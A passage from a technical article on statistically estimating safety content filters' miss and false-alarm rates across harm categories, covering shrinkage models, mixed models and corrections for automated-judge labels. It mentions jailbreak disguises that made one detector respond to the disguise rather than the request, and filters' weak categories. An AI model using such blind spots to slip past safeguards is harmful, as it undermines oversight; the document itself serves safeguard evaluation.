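In its first two examples, the framework uses a half-normal prior with a scale of 0.1 for the spread between domains, which would be risky for a content filter. Luettgau and colleagues describe their priors as mildly informative, and their thousands of items did outweigh this one. But the prior puts 95% probability on spreads below 0.2. Even at a spread of 0.2, if the typical miss rate were 5%, nearly all classes would have miss rates between 3.5% and 7.2%. By a rough calculation for the eleven harm categories, this prior would lower the estimated miss rate for hate speech from 15% to about 8% and raise the estimate for CBRN from 0% to almost 4%.

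The other risk comes from Luettgau and colleagues' rule for comparing results, which treats two systems as performing equally well if one interval lies inside the other. With little data, this can happen merely because one interval is wide. One miss in 20 items gives an exact interval of 0.1% to 24.9%, which contains the interval for 7 misses in 100 (2.9% to 13.9%). The first class could still have a miss rate three times as high as the second.

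### Logit-normal or beta-binomial

Pilditch, also at the UK AI Security Institute, used a simulation to compare the two ways of describing the spread. He generated the data from a beta-binomial model with $a+b=10$, which gives that model an advantage. He simulated nine true average success rates from 0% to 100%, each with 20, 50 or 100 items and ten runs per item. He repeated each of the 27 combinations 25 times.

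For averages between 10% and 90%, the beta-binomial and logit-normal models both had an average absolute error of 2.2 points and intervals 7.0 points wide. At 5% and 95%, the closest match to the filter, both had an error of 1.2 points. But the beta-binomial model sampled less reliably. It had 120 times as many divergences as the logit-normal model in the middle range, 192 times as many at 5% and 95%, and over 9,000 times as many at 0% and 100%. Its effective sample size fell as low as 7, while the logit-normal model's stayed above 3,700.

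Both models' nominal 94% intervals covered the population average only about 80% of the time. Pilditch attributes this to the limited sample sizes and to the models' indirect estimate of that average. The size of the shortfall suggests the second reason. The software averages the success probabilities of the tested items, so its interval describes those items, but the simulation compares it with the average for all possible items. In this design, the choice of items contributes exactly as much variance as the randomness of the answers. An interval that ignores the choice of items is therefore too short by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which reduces 94% coverage to about 82%. The reported width of 7.0 points also fits this explanation, since an interval for all possible items would have to be about 10 points wide.

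NIST's distinction between benchmark and generalized accuracy matters here when someone averages a filter's error rates across classes. The average of the eleven estimated rates describes these eleven categories, and its interval is too narrow for harm categories in general. The estimate for a single class avoids this problem if each item has one verdict, because the binomial model then treats the items as a random sample.

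In the simulation, neither model's intervals ever contained the true average when it was exactly 0% or 100%. Pilditch's software also restricts the log-odds to between −6 and 6, so it cannot represent a rate below 0.25%. An evaluator would have to remove that restriction to find out whether a filter misses one CBRN request in a thousand.

For a single list of classes, the two models give nearly the same results, and the beta-binomial model can be fitted on a grid without a sampler, which avoids the divergences. The logit-normal model is more useful when there are subcategories, repeated runs or other information about the classes, because each only adds a term to the log-odds.

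## Use what is known about the classes and about other classifiers

The models so far use only each class's counts. They shrink the estimates for hate speech and CBRN towards the same value, even if the evaluator knows that most filters miss far more hate speech than requests for chemical weapons. A model can use such knowledge by predicting an error rate for each class and shrinking the class's estimate towards that prediction.

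### Shrink each class towards its own prediction

Survey statisticians have long faced this problem, because a national survey reaches only a few households in each small town. In 1979, Robert Fay and Roger Herriot published a method for estimating incomes in such places, now called the *Fay–Herriot model*. In the notation used above, it is

$$Y_k\sim\text{Normal}(\theta_k,\sigma_k^2),\qquad \theta_k\sim\text{Normal}(f_k,A).$$

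$Y_k$ is the class's own observed rate and $\sigma_k^2$ its sampling variance. The prediction $f_k$ comes from a linear regression on known features of the class, such as the group of harms it belongs to. The estimate is again a weighted average:

$$w_kY_k+(1-w_k)f_k,\qquad w_k=\frac{A}{A+\sigma_k^2}.$$

$A$ now measures how far the true rates lie from their predictions instead of from a common mean. When the predictions are good, $A$ is small and the predictions get most of the weight. If the features don't help predict the rates, the model reduces to ordinary shrinkage.

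Suppose a filter misses 8 of 50 requests about suicide (16%) and 1 of 20 about eating disorders (5%), while its average miss rate across all categories is 5%. The evaluator uses a separate average for these two self-harm categories and assumes that their true miss rates typically differ from it by 3 percentage points, so $A=9$ in squared percentage points.

1. The two categories together have 9 misses in 70. At that rate, the sampling variances are 22.4 for suicide and 56.0 for eating disorders.
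2. Weighting each rate by $1/(A+\sigma_k^2)$ gives a self-harm average of 12.4%, which serves as the prediction for both.
3. The weights on the categories' own rates are $9/31.4=0.29$ and $9/65=0.14$.
4. The estimates are 13.4% for suicide and 11.4% for eating disorders.

Shrinkage towards the overall mean would have left the estimate for eating disorders at 5%. The suicide results more than double that estimate, and the eating disorder results slightly lower the suicide estimate. But the self-harm average has a standard error of 4.6 points, which the formula doesn't account for. The estimate for eating disorders therefore depends mostly on an uncertain average and on the assumption that the two categories are alike.

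### Test the predictions on language-model benchmarks

In 2024, Fogliato and colleagues tested this method by estimating the accuracy of four small language models on subgroups of benchmarks, divided by topic or task. They compared three estimators. The direct estimator is each subgroup's observed accuracy. The regression estimator predicts accuracy from text embeddings (numerical summaries of the questions' content), the language model's confidence in its answers, and indicators for the language model and the task. The empirical Bayes estimator combines the two with the Fay–Herriot weights, but its predictions come from boosted decision trees instead of a linear regression. It estimates $A$ as the average of $(Y_k-f_k)^2-\sigma_k^2$, or as zero if that average is negative. To guard against overfitting, the researchers fitted the regression on one half of the data and applied it to the other.

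They drew small samples from each benchmark, usually with at least ten questions per subgroup, and treated the accuracy on the full benchmark as the true value. Over 1,000 repeated samples, the empirical Bayes estimates had on average 30% less squared error than the direct estimates and 20% less than the regression estimates. The direct estimator would need 43% more questions to reduce its squared error by 30%. The robust intervals described earlier were also about 20% narrower than the direct ones.

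The gain shrinks slowly as subgroups grow. With 10 questions in every subgroup, the median squared error was 19% below that of the direct estimator, and with 50 it was 14% below. The regression alone was 10% better than the direct estimator with 10 questions but 52% worse with 50, because more questions reduce the variance of the direct estimate but not the bias of the regression.

Pooling did not help on the text-generation tasks of BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tests. Most subgroups there are large, so the direct estimates were already good, with a typical error of about 3.2 points. The regression was off by 14 points, and the combination by 4.0. With errors of this size, ideal weighting would have given the regression a weight of only about 5% and would not have increased the error, so the estimated weights were probably wrong for some subgroups.

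Removing the language model indicators or the confidence scores increased the regression's error most, while removing the embeddings or task features made little difference. The regression had mainly learned how good each language model was overall. On two tabular datasets with fewer than ten subgroups, the regression alone performed better than the combination. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that both the regression and $A$ are poorly estimated with so few subgroups, a problem that a list of eleven harm categories would share.

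### Combine attributes to estimate small groups

Classes often combine several attributes, such as harm category, language and type of user. Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, studied a classifier that predicts which diabetes patients will return to hospital. In a sample of 5,000 patients, crossing race, age and gender gives 32 groups. Eight have fewer than 10 patients, and nearly half have fewer than 25.

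Their *structured regression* has an indicator for every single attribute value and one for each of the 32 groups, along with clinical features such as earlier hospital stays. It minimizes

$$\sum_k\frac{(f_k-Y_k)^2}{\sigma_k^2}+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|,$$

where $f_k$ is the fitted value for group $k$ and the $\beta_j$ are the regression coefficients. With $\lambda=0$, the group indicators reproduce each group's own rate. A very large $\lambda$ gives every group the same rate. In between, older women borrow from older men and from younger women. Cross-validation, which tests each setting on data left out of the fit, chooses $\lambda$.

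Because separate variance estimates are unreliable in small groups, Herlihy and colleagues estimate one per-patient variance $\sigma^2$ for all groups and set group $k$'s sampling variance to $\sigma_k^2=\sigma^2/n_k$. In their tests, intervals based on this shared variance had close to nominal coverage, while intervals based on separate estimates had coverage well below nominal. For a filter, a shared variance would overstate the sampling variance for CBRN, where misses are rare, and understate it for hate speech.

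Across 20 samples, structured regression gave much more accurate estimates than calculating each group separately, especially for small groups. Its intervals were up to 20% narrower and still had good coverage. James–Stein and simple empirical Bayes estimates, which use no attributes, were about as accurate, so most of the gain came from pooling data across groups rather than from using attributes.

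Herlihy and colleagues also compared their method with the one in *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021), which models the classifier's numerical scores instead of its errors. On this dataset, the earlier method's estimates were clearly less accurate than those of the three other pooling methods, and its intervals had coverage well below the nominal level. Miller and colleagues had also found slight overconfidence. In their simulations, at least one version of the method beat separate estimates for all six simulated classifiers, but a version without interactions did worse than separate estimates when the simulated data contained interactions. They recommend comparing the model with a simple density estimate for each group on held-out data and using the group's own rate if the model fits worse.

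An apparent interaction can come from treating dependent items as independent. Herlihy and colleagues analyzed 4,282 audio snippets from 105 speakers to see whether speech recognition has errors specific to a combination of race and gender. When they treated the snippets as independent, they found strong evidence for such an interaction. After averaging each speaker's results, they found evidence only for separate effects of race and gender.

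*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, also pools data across several users of one classifier. It treats each group's true error rate as the sum of a shared level, an effect for each attribute and a remainder specific to the group. It chooses the spread of each part by minimizing an estimate of the total squared error, which it can calculate without knowing the true rates. In one test, an income classifier was trained on Californian data, and its error rates by race, sex and age were estimated in 50 other US states and territories. With a tenth of the data, pooling across these places halved the typical error of the estimates and improved them for all but two places. Pooling across only two places gave better estimates than the methods that used one. Most of the benefit came from the shared level and the effects of single attributes, and adding effects for pairs of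 attributes did not improve the estimates further.

Khodak and colleagues warn that shrinkage makes groups look more alike than they are, which can make a classifier seem fairer than it is.

### Pool across filters as well as classes

The *BELLS-O* results form a table of 24 filters by 11 harm categories, so other filters can help predict how Qwen3Guard performs on each. A two-way model for the miss rate of filter $j$ on class $k$ is

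$$\text{logit}(\theta_{jk})=m+s_j+c_k+d_{jk}.$$

The filter effect $s_j$ describes how much a filter misses in general. The class effect $c_k$ describes how hard a class is for all filters, and the interaction $d_{jk}$ is what remains. Each has a normal distribution with its own spread.

The table contains large effects of all three kinds. Overall miss rates run from 5% for Qwen3Guard to 82% for ShieldGemma-2B. Waibl and colleagues found that miss rates averaged over the filters run from 9% for harm to minors to 34% for integrity and quality. Without interactions, any two filters would have a higher miss rate on the same class. Two general-purpose language models used as filters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Mistral's ministral-3b, both miss about 7% of all harmful requests, but gpt-oss-120b misses 25% of hate speech and 2% of privacy requests, while ministral-3b misses 9% and 20%.

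A simpler calculation for Qwen3Guard alone shows how much the other filters could contribute. For each class, take the average miss rate of the other 23 filters and convert it to log-odds. A logistic regression of Qwen3Guard's counts on these values gives

$$\text{logit}(f_k)=-0.46+1.90\,\text{logit}(\text{average of the others}).$$

The observed rates vary around these predictions 1.40 times as much as chance would explain, compared with 5.65 times around the common mean. The moment calculation used earlier then gives $1+99\rho=1.40$ and $a+b\approx250$, so the prediction for each class counts as much as 250 test items, compared with 20 for the common mean. A class's own 100 items get a weight of $100/350$, or 0.29.

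| Class | Other 23 filters | Prediction | Own rate | Combined | Pooled towards common mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 27.2% | 8.9% | 15% | 10.7% | 13.3% |
| Integrity and quality | 35.3% | 16.7% | 12% | 15.3% | 10.8% |
| Self-harm | 23.0% | 6.0% | 9% | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| Harmful manipulation | 26.4% | 8.3% | 7% | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| Privacy | 24.6% | 7.1% | 7% | 7.0% | 6.7% |
| Physical harm | 10.2% | 1.0% | 2% | 1.3% | 2.5% |
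| Illegal activities | 13.6% | 1.9% | 2% | 1.9% | 2.5% |
| Cyber | 14.7% | 2.2% | 1% | 1.9% | 1.7% |
| Harm to minors | 9.8% | 0.9% | 1% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Sexual content | 14.1% | 2.0% | 0% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| CBRN | 9.9% | 1.0% | 0% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Sexual content and CBRN both have zero observed errors, but the estimated error rate for sexual content is now twice as high because other filters miss more sexual content.

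These estimates are less certain than the weights suggest. With eleven classes, the data are compatible with any value of $a+b$ from about 26 upwards, so the right weight on a class's own rate could be anywhere from 0 to 0.79. By a rough calculation, the prediction for CBRN could be anywhere from 0.4% to 2.2%.

All 24 filters also classified the same requests. If the 100 CBRN requests happen to be unusually easy, every filter does well on them, and the other filters' results predict Qwen3Guard's count on this benchmark better than its rate on new requests. 1.40 is therefore probably too low. Adding more filters cannot correct for an unrepresentative set of requests. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) proposes a model for evaluations with few trials and lists shared question difficulty among the things the model leaves out.

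The choice of filters to average over matters too, because general-purpose models and very weak filters can have quite different patterns of errors from Qwen3Guard's. The table uses an average over all 23 filters, including these, and lowers Qwen3Guard's miss rate for hate speech from 15% to 10.7%, as if part of the observed rate were bad luck. But the next five specialized filters in the ranking, which are more like Qwen3Guard than the average system is, missed between 14% and 18% of hate speech, which supports the original 15%.

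A full two-way model can estimate the usual size of interactions from all 264 cells instead of eleven, which gives a much better estimate of how strongly to pool. But it assumes that Qwen3Guard departs from the general pattern about as much as other filters do, and some filters depart a lot. Waibl and colleagues list 30 cases, for requests and responses together, in which a filter's detection rate for one category is at least 20 points below its own overall rate. GPT-5.2, for example, detects 89.5% of all harmful requests but misses a third of those about self-harm. With only ten self-harm items, a model fitted on the assumption that interactions are small would have removed most of this weakness from the estimate.

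The same structure appears wherever several subjects take several tests. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested whether a language model helps novices with five laboratory tasks. The researchers used cross-validation to choose a model that pooled across tasks and gave each participant a skill level over an unpooled model. For clinical trials, *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) distinguishes models that pool over one attribute at a time, such as age, from global models that fit all the attributes together. An evaluator with results by harm category and by language can choose between the same two kinds of model.

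### Add an effect for each test item

A *generalized linear mixed model* can include the difficulty of single items. "Generalized linear" means that effects add up on a scale such as the log-odds, and "mixed" means that some effects are fixed numbers while others come from a shared distribution. For item $i$ in class $k$, the log-odds that filter $j$ misses it become

$$m+s_j+c_k+d_{jk}+q_i,$$

where $q_i$ is the item's difficulty. If one cleverly worded request gets past 20 filters, the model attributes those misses to the request instead of treating them as 20 independent signs that its whole category is hard.

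In the NIST report AI 800-3, Keller and colleagues applied mixed models to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. For generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on all questions like those in the benchmark, the estimates were close to simple averages. The simple average gave the widest intervals, averaging several runs of each question gave narrower ones, and the mixed model gave the narrowest.

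A mixed model of this kind gets its extra precision from extra assumptions. It usually assumes that item difficulties follow a normal distribution, that effects add up on the log-odds scale, and that answers are independent given difficulty and ability. NIST states that the mixed model needs more assumptions than simple averages do, but that the models offer some ways to check them. It reports the gain in precision for well-specified models. A filter's missed requests could easily violate the normality assumption, for example if nearly all requests are trivial and a few exploit a particular gap in the filter's training.

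The difficulty estimates are useful in themselves. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were harder for the language models than physics or biology questions, and the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to the estimated difficulty. In a filter test, items that nearly every system gets wrong would be worth checking for wrong labels.

Mixed models also separate variation between items from inconsistency on a single item. A set of language models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about tables and one about logical fallacies. The models answered individual table questions more consistently than individual fallacy questions, but their performance varied more between table questions. Adding table questions would therefore improve the estimate for that task more than repeating runs would. Repeated runs would be more useful on the fallacy task.

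A single ability per filter may be too simple, because some filters detect malware well and insults poorly. Separate strengths for several capabilities could represent this difference. BenchMIRT, a model from the American AI research institute Ai2, estimates such strengths for language models, along with each question's difficulty and how well it separates strong models from weak ones. It uses data on 100 language models and more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks. With only 24 filters, there would be far less data for estimating separate strengths.

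### Model misses and false alarms together

Most filters compute a score and flag an item if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lets more harmful items pass and flags fewer harmless ones. Suppose the scores in each class are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless items and 3 for harmful ones.

| Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
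|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| 2.0 | 15.9% | 2.3% |

Even with one threshold for all content, classes can differ in the same way. If a filter gives a high score to anything that mentions explosives, it will catch nearly all harmful requests on the subject but also flag questions about mining or fireworks. Shifting both curves relative to the threshold has the same effect as moving the threshold. Across classes, such shifts make low miss rates go with high false-alarm rates. Differences in difficulty make the two error rates rise and fall together, because the curves lie closer together where harmful and harmless items are harder to tell apart.

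In their jailbreak tests, Waibl and colleagues disguised harmful and harmless requests in nine ways. In an extreme case, one specialized detector flagged between 6% and 100% of the harmful requests, depending on the disguise, and its false-alarm rate was always within 12 percentage points of its detection rate. It was reacting to the disguise and hardly at all to the request. Its miss rates alone would have made it look successful on some disguises.

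Medical statisticians use a *bivariate model* to combine studies of a diagnostic test, because the studies often use different thresholds. Applied to classes, it gives each class a miss rate $\theta_k$ and a false-alarm rate $F_k$, and draws their log-odds from a joint normal distribution:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{logit}(\theta_k)\\ \text{logit}(F_k)\end{pmatrix}\sim\text{Normal}\left(\begin{pmatrix}m_\theta\\ m_F\end{pmatrix},\begin{pmatrix}\tau_\theta^2&r\tau_\theta\tau_F\\ r\tau_\theta\tau_F&\tau_F^2\end{pmatrix}\right).$$

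Misses and false alarms then follow separate binomial distributions because they come from different items. The new parameter, the correlation $r$, is negative if classes differ mainly in their effective threshold and positive if they differ mainly in difficulty.

The correlation lets harmless items inform the estimate of the miss rate. If $F_k$ is known, the expected log-odds of a miss are

$$m_\theta+r\,\frac{\tau_\theta}{\tau_F}\,\bigl(\text{logit}(F_k)-m_F\bigr).$$

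If $r=-0.6$, then with the earlier Qwen3Guard values of $m_\theta=-3.46$ and $\tau_\theta=1.28$, the predicted miss rate falls from 3.0% to 1.4% for a class whose false-alarm log-odds are one standard deviation above average. The gain is modest, because the remaining standard deviation of the miss log-odds is still $\sqrt{1-r^2}=0.8$ times the original. This method is most useful for a class like CBRN, for which harmless questions about chemistry are much easier to collect than real attempts to build a weapon.

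Modeling the miss and false-alarm rates together also avoids averaging each one separately across classes, which can make a filter look worse than it is. Suppose three classes have the two score curves above, but with effective thresholds of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. Their miss rates and false-alarm rates both average 12.7%, but a filter with the same separation between the curves could achieve 6.7% for both at a single threshold. Miller and colleagues cite the same problem in comparisons of AI systems with panels of medical experts, where separately averaging the experts' rates of correct positives and correct negatives understates their performance.

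The *BELLS-O* data can't support a bivariate model of the harm categories, because the 300 harmless requests belong to none of them. Even with harmless items for each category, eleven classes would be too few to estimate the correlation precisely. If both true error rates were known exactly for all eleven and their correlation was −0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.9 to 0. A prior on $r$ would then largely determine how much the estimate of one error rate affects the estimate of the other.

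If the filter reports its scores, the method of Miller and colleagues models their distribution for harmful and for harmless items in each group, then calculates both error rates at any threshold. This uses more of the data than counting misses does, because a harmful item that barely exceeded the threshold is also evidence that similar items could be missed. But for a filter that misses 1% of harmful requests, the estimate depends on the far tail of the fitted curve, where there are almost no data. With the bell curves above, a threshold 2.33 standard deviations below the harmful mean gives a miss rate of 1%. If the true distribution is instead a $t$ distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same standard deviation, which has heavier tails, the miss rate at that threshold is about 1.4%.

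## Add labels from automated judges without inheriting their errors

The models so far extract more information from the labels an evaluator already has. A *judge*, an automated model that labels items in place of people, can add thousands more labels at little cost. Most judges are language models given written instructions, and some of their labels are wrong. When a classifier rarely errs, the judge's mistakes can easily outnumber the classifier's.

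### How a good judge swamps a low miss rate

Suppose a monitor watches AI agents and writes a short report on each session. An evaluator has 10,000 sessions in which an agent leaked private data, and wants to know how often the report fails to identify the leak. The true miss rate is 1%, so the monitor catches 9,900 leaks and misses 100. An automated judge reads the reports and mislabels 2% of the catches and 2% of the misses. It labels 98 real misses and 198 catches as misses, so the estimated miss rate is 296 out of 10,000, or 2.96%. About two thirds of the misses it counts are actually catches. Judging more sessions would narrow the confidence interval, but around 2.96% rather than 1%.

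*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that raw counts from an imperfect judge overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones. If the judge is equally accurate on both kinds of item, its raw counts overstate any miss rate below 50% and understate any above it.

For a content filter, the distortion is worse because the judge usually has to label which requests are harmful. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the filter misses 10 of them and correctly passes all 9,000 harmless ones. A judge that mislabels 2% of the harmful requests and 2% of the harmless ones would label 1,160 requests harmful, of which the filter passed about 190. The estimated miss rate would therefore be 16% instead of the true 1%.

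### Correct the count with the judge's own error rates

Let the judge's *sensitivity*, Se, be the share of true misses that it counts as misses, and its *specificity*, Sp, the share of catches that it counts as catches. If the true miss rate is $\theta$, the expected share of items that the judge counts as misses is

$$p=\text{Se}\,\theta+(1-\text{Sp})(1-\theta).$$

Solving for $\theta$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

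$$\theta=\frac{p+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

For the monitor, this is $(0.0296-0.02)/0.96$, or exactly 1%. For a content filter, the evaluator can correct the count of harmful requests separately among passed and flagged requests, then calculate the miss rate from the two corrected counts.

If the judge's error rates were known, the corrected rate would have a standard error of 0.18 percentage points. In practice the evaluator has to estimate them from items that people have also labeled. Suppose people label another 500 sessions, drawn at random, and find 6 misses and 494 catches. The judge counts all 6 misses correctly but also counts 11 of the catches as misses. Its estimated sensitivity is 100% and its specificity 97.8%, so the corrected miss rate is 0.75%. With $N$ items that only the judge has labeled, and $n_1$ misses and $n_0$ catches that people have confirmed, the variance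 is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{N}+(1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{\text{Sp}(1-\text{Sp})}{n_0}+\theta^2\,\dfrac{\text{Se}(1-\text{Se})}{n_1}}{(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)^2}.$$

The standard error is now 0.70 points, four times as large as before and nearly as large as the estimate. The middle term, which arises because the evaluator saw only 11 catches that the judge counted wrongly, makes up 94% of the variance. The evaluator would have done better to use the 500 human labels alone, which give a miss rate of 1.2% with a standard error of 0.49 points.

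Even 0.70 points is too small, because the judge recognized all six misses, which makes the last term zero, as if the judge's sensitivity were known to be perfect. The exact 95% interval for six out of six runs from 54% to 100%, and with a sensitivity of 54% the corrected miss rate would be 1.4%. Lee and colleagues handle this by adding one right and one wrong verdict to each of the two calibration counts. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses posteriors with a Jeffreys prior for the same purpose. Its correction cut a difference between two experimental conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7.

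*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when Se + Sp − 1 is small, meaning the judge is hardly better than chance. For rare errors, the numerator is usually the first problem, because $p$ barely exceeds the judge's false positive rate and can fall below it by chance. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often pairs of reviews make similar points. The judge had a specificity of 91/94, so any observed share below 3.2% was corrected to zero. That cutoff is based on three mistakes by the judge, and its exact confidence interval runs from 0.7% to 9%.

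Error rates are also hard to correct when the judge has low sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with AI agents that handle transactions. On one dataset it flagged nothing, so no correction could recover the true rate. If such a judge flags one item in ten, the true share of defective items could be anywhere from roughly 29% to 56%.

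Lee and colleagues argue that the Rogan–Gladen correction, unlike its main rivals, remains unbiased when the calibration items differ from the test items. This is true if the share of misses differs but the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Using error rates estimated once across all classes can therefore bias the estimate for a single class. If the judge wrongly counts 2% of catches as misses on average but 3% in one class, the correction turns a true miss rate of 1% in that class into about 2%.

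### Use the judge to reduce noise

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It takes the judge's average over the large set and adds the average difference between the human and the judge's labels, measured on the items that have both. Let $Y$ be 1 if people call an item a miss and $f$ be 1 if the judge does. If people have labeled $n$ items and only the judge has labeled another $N$, the estimate is

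$$\hat\theta=\bar f_N+(\bar Y_n-\bar f_n).$$

For the monitor, this is 2.96% + (1.2% − 3.4%) = 0.76%. The estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is, provided that people label a random sample of the class. But a bad judge makes it noisy, so an improved version, often called PPI++, gives the judge a weight $\lambda$:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar Y_n+\lambda\,(\bar f_N-\bar f_n).$$

With $\lambda=0$, the estimate uses only the human labels, and $\lambda=1$ gives the original estimate. The judge found misses in 3.4% of the 500 human-labeled sessions and 2.96% of the other 10,000. This suggests that the human-labeled sample happened to contain slightly too many real misses, so the formula lowers the estimate by $\lambda$ times the gap.

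Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the variance for any fixed weight:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta_\lambda)=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}+\lambda^2\sigma_f^2\left(\frac1N+\frac1n\right)-\frac{2\lambda\,\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{n}.$$

The best weight and the resulting variance are

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\text{Cov}(Y,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\sigma_f^2},\qquad \text{Var}(\hat\theta_{\lambda^*})=\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\left(1-\rho^2\,\frac{N}{n+N}\right),$$

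where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and the judge's labels. For the monitor, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The judge counts 17 of the 500 human-labeled sessions as misses, so $\sigma_f^2=0.034\times0.966=0.0328$.
2. Six sessions are misses according to both, so the covariance is $6/500-0.012\times0.034=0.0116$.
3. The weight is $0.0116/(1.05\times0.0328)=0.34$.
4. The estimate is $1.2\%+0.34\times(2.96\%-3.4\%)=1.05\%$.
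5. The squared correlation is 0.345, which gives a standard error of 0.40 points.

| Method | Estimated miss rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's count alone | 2.96% | 0.17 |
| Human labels alone | 1.20% | 0.49 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.75% | 0.70 |
| PPI, $\lambda=1$ | 0.76% | 0.68 |
| PPI, tuned | 1.05% | 0.40 |

The judge's count has the smallest standard error, but it is the only estimate whose 95% interval excludes the true rate of 1%. Tuned PPI is the only method that improves on using the human labels alone, and it does so modestly. The 10,000 judge verdicts help about as much as 245 more human labels would.

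When there are far more judge labels than human ones, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about $\rho^2$. This saving depends heavily on how common the classifier's errors are. At an error rate of 30%, a judge that is right 98% of the time has a $\rho^2$ of 0.91 and saves about nine human labels in ten. At an error rate of 1%, the same judge has a $\rho^2$ of 0.32 and saves only about a third. At that lower rate, a judge that overlooks half of the classifier's errors but never marks a correct classification as an error would save about half. When errors are rare, the judge's specificity therefore matters more than its overall accuracy.

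The ranking in the table also holds in theory. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with yes-or-no labels and large samples, tuned PPI has the smallest variance any such method can achieve, and Rogan–Gladen is always less precise than even untuned PPI. They simulated sets of 2,000 items with 20 to 200 human labels and judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. When sensitivity and specificity were equal, the tuned intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than the untuned ones. With the worst judge, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones. But the simulated rates ran from 10% to 90%, so the good coverage they report for tuned PPI is weak evidence about its coverage at a miss rate of 1%.

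### Shrink the estimates towards the judge

Five hundred human labels in each of eleven classes would be 5,500 labels. Li and Ignatiadis (2025), in *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation*, reduce the need for them by combining PPI with empirical Bayes shrinkage. Their method, PAS, first calculates the tuned PPI estimate for each class, with variance $v_k$, and then moves it towards the judge's average for that class:

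$$\hat\theta_k^{\text{PAS}}=\frac{\omega}{\omega+v_k}\,\hat\theta_k^{\text{PPI}}+\frac{v_k}{\omega+v_k}\,\bar f_{N,k}.$$

These are the Fay–Herriot weights, with the judge's average as the prediction. All classes share $\omega$, which is large if the judge's averages tend to be far from the truth. PAS sets $\omega$ by minimizing an estimate of the total squared error. That estimate has to account for the correlation between the two quantities that PAS combines, since both use the judge's verdicts. As the number of classes grows, the average squared error of PAS becomes at least as low as that of the judge's averages or tuned PPI, whichever is lower.

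Li and Ignatiadis tested it on the average star ratings of 200 Amazon products and on the share of spiral galaxies in 122 groups of galaxies. They randomly chose 20% of the items to treat as human-labeled, and repeated this 200 times. The table gives the mean squared error, multiplied by 1,000. One of the two judges for the Amazon reviews had additional training on reviews of other products.

| | Amazon, trained judge | Amazon, untrained judge | Galaxies |
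|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 24.3 | 24.3 | 2.07 |
| Judge's average | 3.9 | 41.3 | 7.20 |
| Tuned PPI | 6.3 | 10.6 | 1.03 |
| PAS | 3.3 | 8.5 | 0.89 |

PAS had the lowest error each time, even when the judge's averages were much worse than the human labels. PAS improved on tuned PPI by 48% with the good judge but only 13% for the galaxies. It was closer to the truth than the human labels alone for 67% of the galaxy groups, about the same share as tuned PPI, and further from it for the rest.

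For a filter with low miss rates, PAS would probably do little. The judge in the monitor example is off by two points, while tuned PPI is off by about 0.4 points. If every class were like this, PAS would leave about 96% of the weight on each class's own estimate. Shrinkage would help more if the evaluator first removed the part of the judge's bias that all classes share. PAS also doesn't provide intervals. Li and Ignatiadis suggest building on the robust intervals of Armstrong and colleagues, but the resulting intervals would guarantee coverage only on average across classes.

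### Learn the judge's calibration from other classes

*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (Emmenegger, Stahler and Podimata, 2026) presents methods that use information from other classes without shrinking the estimates. The main method, GREPPI, handles each class in three steps.

1. Using the human labels from all the *other* classes, fit a curve that converts the judge's score into the label people would be expected to give. Emmenegger and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never decreases.
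2. Apply the curve to every judge score in the class.
3. Use the converted scores in the PPI formula, with the class's own human labels for the correction.

If the curve fits a class poorly, the correction removes the resulting bias and the interval becomes wider. Each class's interval therefore remains valid even if the classes differ, at least when samples are large enough for the normal approximation. This is a stronger guarantee than average coverage, but every class still needs its own random sample of human labels.

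A second method, AREPPI, mixes the shared curve with one fitted to the class's own labels, using the mixture that correlates best with those labels. In simulations, it did better than GREPPI when the classes had very different curves, but worse when the curves were similar and there were few labels.

The curve has to bend to be of any use in large samples. Emmenegger and colleagues define the target as the average over a fixed set of $N$ items, including the $n$ human-labeled ones, which corresponds to NIST's benchmark accuracy. The variance with the best weight is

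$$\frac1n\left(1-\frac nN\right)S_Y^2\,(1-\rho^2),$$

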